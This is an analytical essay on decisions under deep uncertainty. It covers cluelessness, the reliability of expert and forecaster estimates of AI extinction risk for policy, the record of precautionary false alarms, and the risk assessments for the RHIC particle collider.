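The rules that favoured the grant all relied on the assumption that the programme would help, but research on a danger can also make that danger more likely. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that the technology to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

Hilary Greaves examined this kind of doubt in *Cluelessness* (2016). Some doubts about the future are harmless. Helping a stranger across the road might delay a meeting, change which child somebody conceives, and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant. But not helping could do the same, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to, so the possibilities seem to cancel out. Greaves was more worried by cases where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, preventing malaria deaths affects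 the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this will turn out to be good and that it will turn out to be bad.

Andreas Mogensen combined this problem with imprecise probabilities in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He considered donors who care about all the effects of their gifts, even in the distant future, and who think one gift is better than another only if every reasonable probability supports it. He argued that such donors may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, because the unknown long-term effects could outweigh the lives the malaria charity saves. He did not claim that the two charities are equally good. Mogensen concluded that no convincing theory of decision both takes this uncertainty seriously and supports the way people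 who care about the distant future usually rank charities.

Suppose the $50 million programme might either lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% or raise it to 21%, and nobody can say which is more likely. At the high end of the range for the hazard, the worst expected loss is about $105 billion with the programme and $100 billion without it. A funder who wants to minimise the worst expected loss will refuse. A funder who minimises regret will also refuse, because the largest possible regret is $5.05 billion if they pay and $4.95 billion if they refuse. A funder who waits for every probability to agree will still have no answer.

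A funder with precise probabilities can reach a decision, but a change of one percentage point can reverse it. If the hazard is 5% likely to arise, the programme breaks even when the funder is 50.5% confident that it will help. At 51%, its net value is $50 million, and at 50% it is minus $50 million. Hardly anyone could defend a judgement that fine about research that has not begun. Better knowledge of how likely the hazard is to arise would not help much, because even if it were certain to arise, the funder would still need to know whether the programme was more likely to help than to harm.

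Cluelessness is a stronger objection to some projects than to others. A telescope that looks for asteroids is hard to turn into a weapon, whereas a project that makes AI systems more capable in order to study them could do harm in an obvious way. The objection also applies to turning the programme down, because every option has unknown effects and a funder cannot be sure that the future will be better without the programme.

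### Choices and the numbers behind them

Supporters of single probabilities reply that the funder has to choose anyway. The economist Milton Friedman followed the statistician Leonard Savage in rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty, and held that one may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, given the other figures, a funder who refuses the $50 million grant acts as if the hazard were at most 0.05% likely to arise, and one who pays acts as if it were at least that likely. If the choice implies something about the probability, it seems better to state a number that others can criticise.

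One choice shows only whether the funder acts as if the probability is above or below 0.05%. The most it would pay shows more. A funder who would pay up to $500 million for the same programme acts as if the probability were 0.5%, and one who would pay only up to $5 million acts as if it were 0.005%. But an undecided funder may have no settled maximum. If it thought paying $50 million and refusing were equally good, a discount of one dollar would persuade it to pay. If it can't compare them, even a discount of $1 million may not. Defenders of imprecise probability take this as evidence that being undecided differs from being indifferent, and that a single number describes only indifference.

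Elster thought that being able to get a number from someone was no reason to act on it. Sunstein agrees, and notes that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two dogs make. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objected that having to name a number doesn't give a person who names 0.8 a reason for 0.8. So a choice doesn't justify the probability it implies. But the funder still has to choose, and the rules for deciding with a range of probabilities have hidden numbers of their own, such as the midpoint in the regret rule.

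Someone who prefers single probabilities can also put a probability on each figure in the range and take the weighted average. If the funder is 90% confident in 0.005% and 10% confident in 5%, the average is about 0.5%, and the programme has a net value of about $450 million. The programme breaks even if the funder gives the 5% figure about a 0.9% chance of being right, so a funder who refuses on these assumptions must be more than 99% sure of the lower figure.

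A sceptic can then ask where the 0.9% comes from, and whether it also needs a range. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks such questions would never end, so people should stop at a single probability. The encyclopedia entry's practical answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires, and for some problems that means a set of probabilities. In the funder's case, a 1% weight on the higher figure supports the grant but a 0.1% weight does not, and the evidence may be too thin to choose between those two weights.

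## Whether expert estimates are reliable enough to guide public policy

A government may need better reasons than a foundation to act on a rough estimate, because it spends other people's money and can forbid them to do things. A foundation that cannot defend a 1% weight over a 0.1% weight can still pick one and spend its own money accordingly. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is good enough to guide public policy.

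They largely agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, do not object to such forecasts as research, and think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A private foundation considering the $50 million programme could therefore accept their whole argument and still use an estimate.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from political legitimacy that a liberal democracy should not take away people's freedom because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. If a ministry stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and run, the firms and researchers who rely on such models would lose the most. They could fairly ask how the ministry arrived at its probability, and a 5% estimate from a panel of forecasters would hardly satisfy them.

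A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to a reference class, a group of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

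A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain, which is a much less reliable assumption than those used for asteroids. Even if they are right, their estimates only help predict whether AGI will be built, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

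The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the subjects on which forecasters have shown skill are just as unrelated to human extinction from AI.

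P(doom) is an informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are guesses. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for a P(doom) about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then translate back into vague fears.

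### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even a long record of good forecasts may reveal little about how well a person judges very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, reporting even a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

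Whether expert estimates are reliable enough to guide public policy depends on how one scores them. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and does not happen, a cautious forecaster who said 1% does worse than one who said 0.1% by about 0.009 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. On a question where both said 70%, a forecaster's logarithmic score is 0.85 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't. That difference, which is due to luck, is as large as the gap between the two forecasters on more than ninety of the rare events.

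The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up a hundredth of the total. On those events, their logarithmic scores differ by up to about 0.01 on average, so the difference over all events is of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For the Brier score, it is of the order of 1 in a million. Halving a difference quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it through random noise, so detecting these differences would take about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

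These totals assume that the two people answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events dominates the comparison. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts for either score. An examiner who looked only at the events that the cautious forecaster put at 1% would need about a thousand. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that were almost impossible, none would happen, which would be only about 5% likely if the 1% figures were right.

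Overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected when there are hundreds of comparable events, as in aviation, but there is no such series of events for human extinction. A forecaster could build a record on other unlikely events, such as coups or epidemics, but a sceptic could still doubt that the skill carries over to AI. The thought experiment is less general than it looks, though Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for extinction from AI, the case that concerns them.

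The logarithmic score also penalizes errors unevenly. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens loses an infinite number of points. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters with a wide range of plausible values have a reason to report the higher end, though they note that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. For the funder who was 90% confident in 0.005% and 10% confident in 5%, the mean was about a hundred times the value they thought most likely. Reporting only the mean could therefore mislead an official who wants to know which value a forecaster thinks most likely. But the mean is the right figure for an expected-value calculation, so a funder who uses it that way has no reason to lower it.

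### The forecasting tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust its numbers but think it was the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. They worked through 172 questions, with incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

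Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about the distant future, the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. In some earlier tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method, called reciprocal scoring, had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it assumes people get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that the tournament's median forecasts are public, future participants could start from those.

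The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds during the debate, even among the most active participants. A later study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The debate therefore gives officials little basis for choosing between the two groups' estimates.

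By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, giving probabilities that were too low to the progress that actually occurred.

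| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

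Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that anyone using such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The follow-up weakens that advice. If the four outcomes were independent tests, together they would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same rapid progress in language models lies behind all four. Any one alone would favour the experts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1.

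It also doesn't follow that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth. Faster progress makes it more likely that someone will build dangerous AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that exam scores are a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers. And the domain experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate questions. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

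Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Participants easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, so they had some skill.

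The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, so that accuracy doesn't help to settle which long-run estimates to trust. If the most accurate people had consistently given low figures, officials would have had some reason to favor them. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, a weak link could have gone undetected. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

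### Newer panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

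To combine these estimates into a single probability of catastrophe, an official would also need the probability of each kind of progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, with the rest presumably in between. A reader objected that the announcement had misreported the answers, so the probability of catastrophe depends on another forecast that is in dispute.

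AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more people. It sent out the latest round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

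| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
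| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The questions in the table differ, so the figures do not show a trend from 3% to 10%. Permanent disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far from extinction. Only the two AI Impacts rows are directly comparable, and even there the change may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two more people in every hundred had given less than 10%, the median would have been lower, perhaps as low as 5%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

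AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment therefore account for only about 4% of the addresses. The researchers who did not reply may hold similar views or very different ones. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and that the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

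Small changes in wording can have large effects on expert estimates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the survey's authors are unsure of the reason. Answers about extinction seem less sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, between a third and a half of respondents gave extinction a chance above 10% on each of four versions of the question, according to an AI Impacts statement quoted by DailyAI.

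Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how the survey frames its extinction question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to various criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 and said that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a very similar question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

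The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the main lesson is how widely the estimates vary. A quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania writes that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that these researchers can't agree on anything. An official who quoted only the median of 10% would hide this disagreement and give the public the wrong idea of how much the experts know.

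Individual researchers' figures are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

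Future estimates may agree more closely without being any better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people with little evidence would start from published medians and adjust them slightly. Language models are an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers who answered in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce their training data, including published polls of experts. If an official asked several chatbots to check the survey, their answers might therefore just repeat its results.

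### The record of past alarms

If most expert warnings about new dangers proved false, officials would have reason to discount new ones. Critics of the precautionary principle often say that governments regulate many harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, tested this claim by examining 88 alleged false alarms in health or environmental regulation.

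They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67% on the scale they used) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then on national reviews, and then on the scientific literature. Only four of the 88 cases met the standard: the US response to swine flu in 1976, the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, the regulation of food irradiation, and measures against southern corn leaf blight.

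In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. For example, a US government research programme found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive eastern spruce and fir forests, though critics had dismissed it as little or no threat to American forests. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The remaining cases included alarms that had led to no regulation, and measures that had reduced one risk but created another.

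We can't infer how often alarms turn out to be false from the figure of four out of 88, because Hansen and Tickner began with lists of alleged mistakes, most of them from a few books and articles, and did not count all the precautionary measures that governments have taken. Their list would also miss any false alarm that nobody had complained about. If we leave out the uncertain cases and compare only the four false alarms with the roughly thirty real dangers, about one in eight was a false alarm.

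Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also excludes mistakes that would matter to a funder. They set aside the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles vaccine and autism because no government regulated in response. A funder who had paid for research on either link would still have paid to study a danger that did not exist. They also do not treat a decision to study a suspected risk as a regulatory measure, so an unnecessary research programme could never count as a false alarm.

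The record is more useful on the harm false alarms do. Most of the harm was economic, but the swine flu response led to some deaths and took resources away from other health problems. Hansen and Tickner found few similarities in when and why people had wrongly believed in the four dangers, and concluded that each risk is unique. Officials can therefore learn little about AI from the saccharin case. Later studies are also unlikely to show with high confidence that an extinction risk was never real, because humanity would probably survive even if the risk had been 5%.

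### Uncertainty on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know what would raise it. The reader accepted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

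Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, while people who want to leave others alone need not. Many legal systems work this way, and a court can acquit a defendant without proof of innocence. The principle explains why a state may need better evidence for a ban than for doing nothing. It does not show that doing nothing is safe, and a catastrophe would also take away the freedom of the people it killed.

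How strongly the principle applies depends on the policy. A ban on open models takes something away from identifiable people. A $50 million research grant costs each taxpayer very little, and governments regularly fund research that may come to nothing. An official could therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence for the ban than for the grant, even if both rested on the same estimate.

Friedman's point that a refusal also implies a probability applies to governments too. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government that turns down the $50 million programme has only declined to rely on a number it cannot defend. But whatever the government's reason, the programme does not run, and if the hazard was in fact 5% likely, the expected loss is the same.

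Low estimates can mislead too, because forecasters may assume that governments will act. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. One of Hanania's readers concluded that low forecasts do not show that regulation is unnecessary, since the forecasters may be predicting that regulation will work.

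Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. For asteroids, one can ask what would happen if nobody did anything. The reader doubted that this question makes sense for AI, because people create the danger themselves and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Without such a baseline, it is hard to work out how much any particular policy would change the risk.

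Forecasters also argue that giving numbers makes them accountable. If the tournament's participants had written only that AI progress would be "moderate", nobody could have shown in 2025 how far off they were. Some of the remaining questions could be even more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which domain experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't.

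Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of milestones can be useful to governments, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The 2026 panel's question on restricting an AI release had a similar problem. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

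Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The panel also asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If many years pass without such an event, that would be a reason to doubt the people who expected one. But a forecaster could be right about every smaller disaster and still be wrong about extinction, so a good record on the testable forecasts is only partial evidence that the extinction forecast is reliable.

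### Policies for a range of estimates

An eightfold disagreement about a probability matters to a policy decision only if the break-even probability lies between the two estimates. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. There are about eight billion people, so at $10 million per life, and ignoring future generations, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The restriction would then be worth about $30 trillion on the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and $240 trillion on the AI experts' estimate of 3%. Both figures are well above the cost, so the two groups could agree on the restriction without settling which estimate is right. One of Hanania's readers similarly thinks that probabilities of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies.

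The break-even probability in this example is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, and at 0.01% the restriction would cost more than it was worth. They also warn that when billions of lives are at stake, this kind of arithmetic can make an unfounded probability seem to justify draconian measures. The assumption that the restriction would remove a tenth of the risk is no better founded. If the restriction raised the risk by a tenth, as its opponents fear, the $30 trillion and the $240 trillion would be losses, and a higher P(doom) would strengthen the case against it.

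In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. This resembles robust decision-making, but they add the condition that a policy must be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that reducing uncertainty should be a policy goal in its own right, and that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks.

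Other benefits can make a policy much less dependent on the estimate. If the $50 million programme also produced $40 million of ordinary benefits, such as software that is harder to attack, only $10 million would have to come from preventing the catastrophe, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.05% to 0.01%. If the ordinary benefits exceeded $50 million, the government would not need an estimate, provided that the research did not make the danger worse.

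If applied strictly, though, this condition strongly favours low estimates. A government that approves only policies that would be worthwhile at a probability of zero would reject the original programme whether the hazard was 0.005% or 5% likely to arise. At 5%, it would give up a net value of $4.95 billion. A government might also have adopted policies with large ordinary benefits anyway, and these may not be enough if the danger is serious.

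The researchers in the 2024 survey agreed more about research than about restrictions. According to Portfolio, 72% wanted more work on AI safety, or much more. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for research may be common partly because it requires little of the people who answer surveys, and it does not prove that the research would work. But a government that wanted to act on this survey could more easily defend a research budget than a limit on development, because people who disagree widely about P(doom) can still support the same budget.

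## How far to trust a calculated tiny probability: the particle collider dispute

Forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on neither a tested theory nor a record of past cases. Physicists who studied the dangers of particle colliders had well-tested theory and billions of years of astronomical evidence, and they calculated probabilities far below those AI researchers give. Critics then asked how small such a probability has to be for the risk to be acceptable, and whether anyone should believe a figure that small.

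### Strange matter and the evidence from the sky

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains. In 1999, before it started running, newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strange matter, a hypothetical substance that contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it is called a strangelet.

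Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how the disaster would unfold. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The larger strangelet might then become negative again and absorb another nucleus. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material like an ordinary atom.

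A second team, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, reviewed the danger for Brookhaven in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and listed four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets last long enough to do damage, and their stable form be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Theory counts against all four, especially the last, since making a cold, dense strangelet in a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One estimate that deliberately erred on the high side was one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. The plan for RHIC was about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

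Both teams also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei and have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet made on the Moon might be moving so fast that it would break up before stopping. At RHIC, the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest.

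Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they produced would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and make those stars explode. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this rate, they calculated that a RHIC collision had less than 1 chance in 10¹⁹ of making a dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk was below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

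### From a small probability to expected deaths

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, told them in January 2000 that this last claim did not follow. If the risk were as high as their limit, a run of 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. His larger objection was that both teams had judged the probabilities without considering what was at stake. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive.

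| Evidence | Main assumption | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova rate | Strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernova rate | Strangelets destroy stars very slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Iron nuclei at lower energies behave like gold at RHIC | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon | Very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energies do so | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
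| Survival of the Moon | Iron nuclei at RHIC's energy do so | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The published versions of the highest figure differ. The first version of the Brookhaven review gave limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, and said that they left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the revised version omitted that phrase and refined the calculation, which made each limit ten times lower. Kent then accidentally doubled the higher of the new limits, to 2 in 100,000, and corrected it to 1 in 100,000 only in 2015. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, again recalls a limit of 2 in 100,000 and about 100,000 deaths. This seems to be the uncorrected limit, since the corrected one gives 60,000 deaths.

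These are upper limits, so they do not mean that anyone expected RHIC to kill 60,000 people. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was right. But he thought that people who relied on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and if people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Someone who rejects expected value at very small probabilities could agree with him, but would need to defend that view of risk, and physics cannot settle whether it is right.

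Kent also guessed that the first review had been so reassuring because the Moon's survival is strong evidence against a high risk of catastrophe at RHIC, even though it is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. On one of the review's sets of assumptions, if a catastrophe had been nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, we would expect only one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. To rule out a level of risk with 95% confidence, the limits in the table would have to be about three times higher.

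The revised review does not try to say what risk would be acceptable. Jaffe and colleagues write that the case for safety rests on theory, and that no limit can be set if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepted that this position might be defensible, but objected that the public had heard a different case and that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version of the review.

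### How small is small enough?

Kent based his standard on how governments treat other hazards. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. Killing six billion would be roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a risk a billion times smaller, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. By that standard, the limit of 2 in a billion per year for RHIC is two million times too high.

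The comparison depends on how one reads the British rule. Kent treated it as a limit on accidents that kill about five people, and scaled it by the number of deaths. If it instead limits the danger to each exposed person, RHIC meets it easily, because nobody would face a risk above 2 in a billion per year, 500 times below one in a million. Oddly, though, this reading would make a risk to five people and the same risk to everyone on Earth equally acceptable.

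Kent's standard becomes stricter still if future people count. He supposed that ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁷ lives. The acceptable risk would then fall to about 10⁻²² per year. He acknowledged that this was controversial, and offered 10⁻¹⁵ for people who give future lives no weight.

One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of the research. Kent partly agreed, noting that a discovery might one day save many lives, though it might also do great harm. But he pointed out that the public had been told the risk was negligible, and that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible.

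Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

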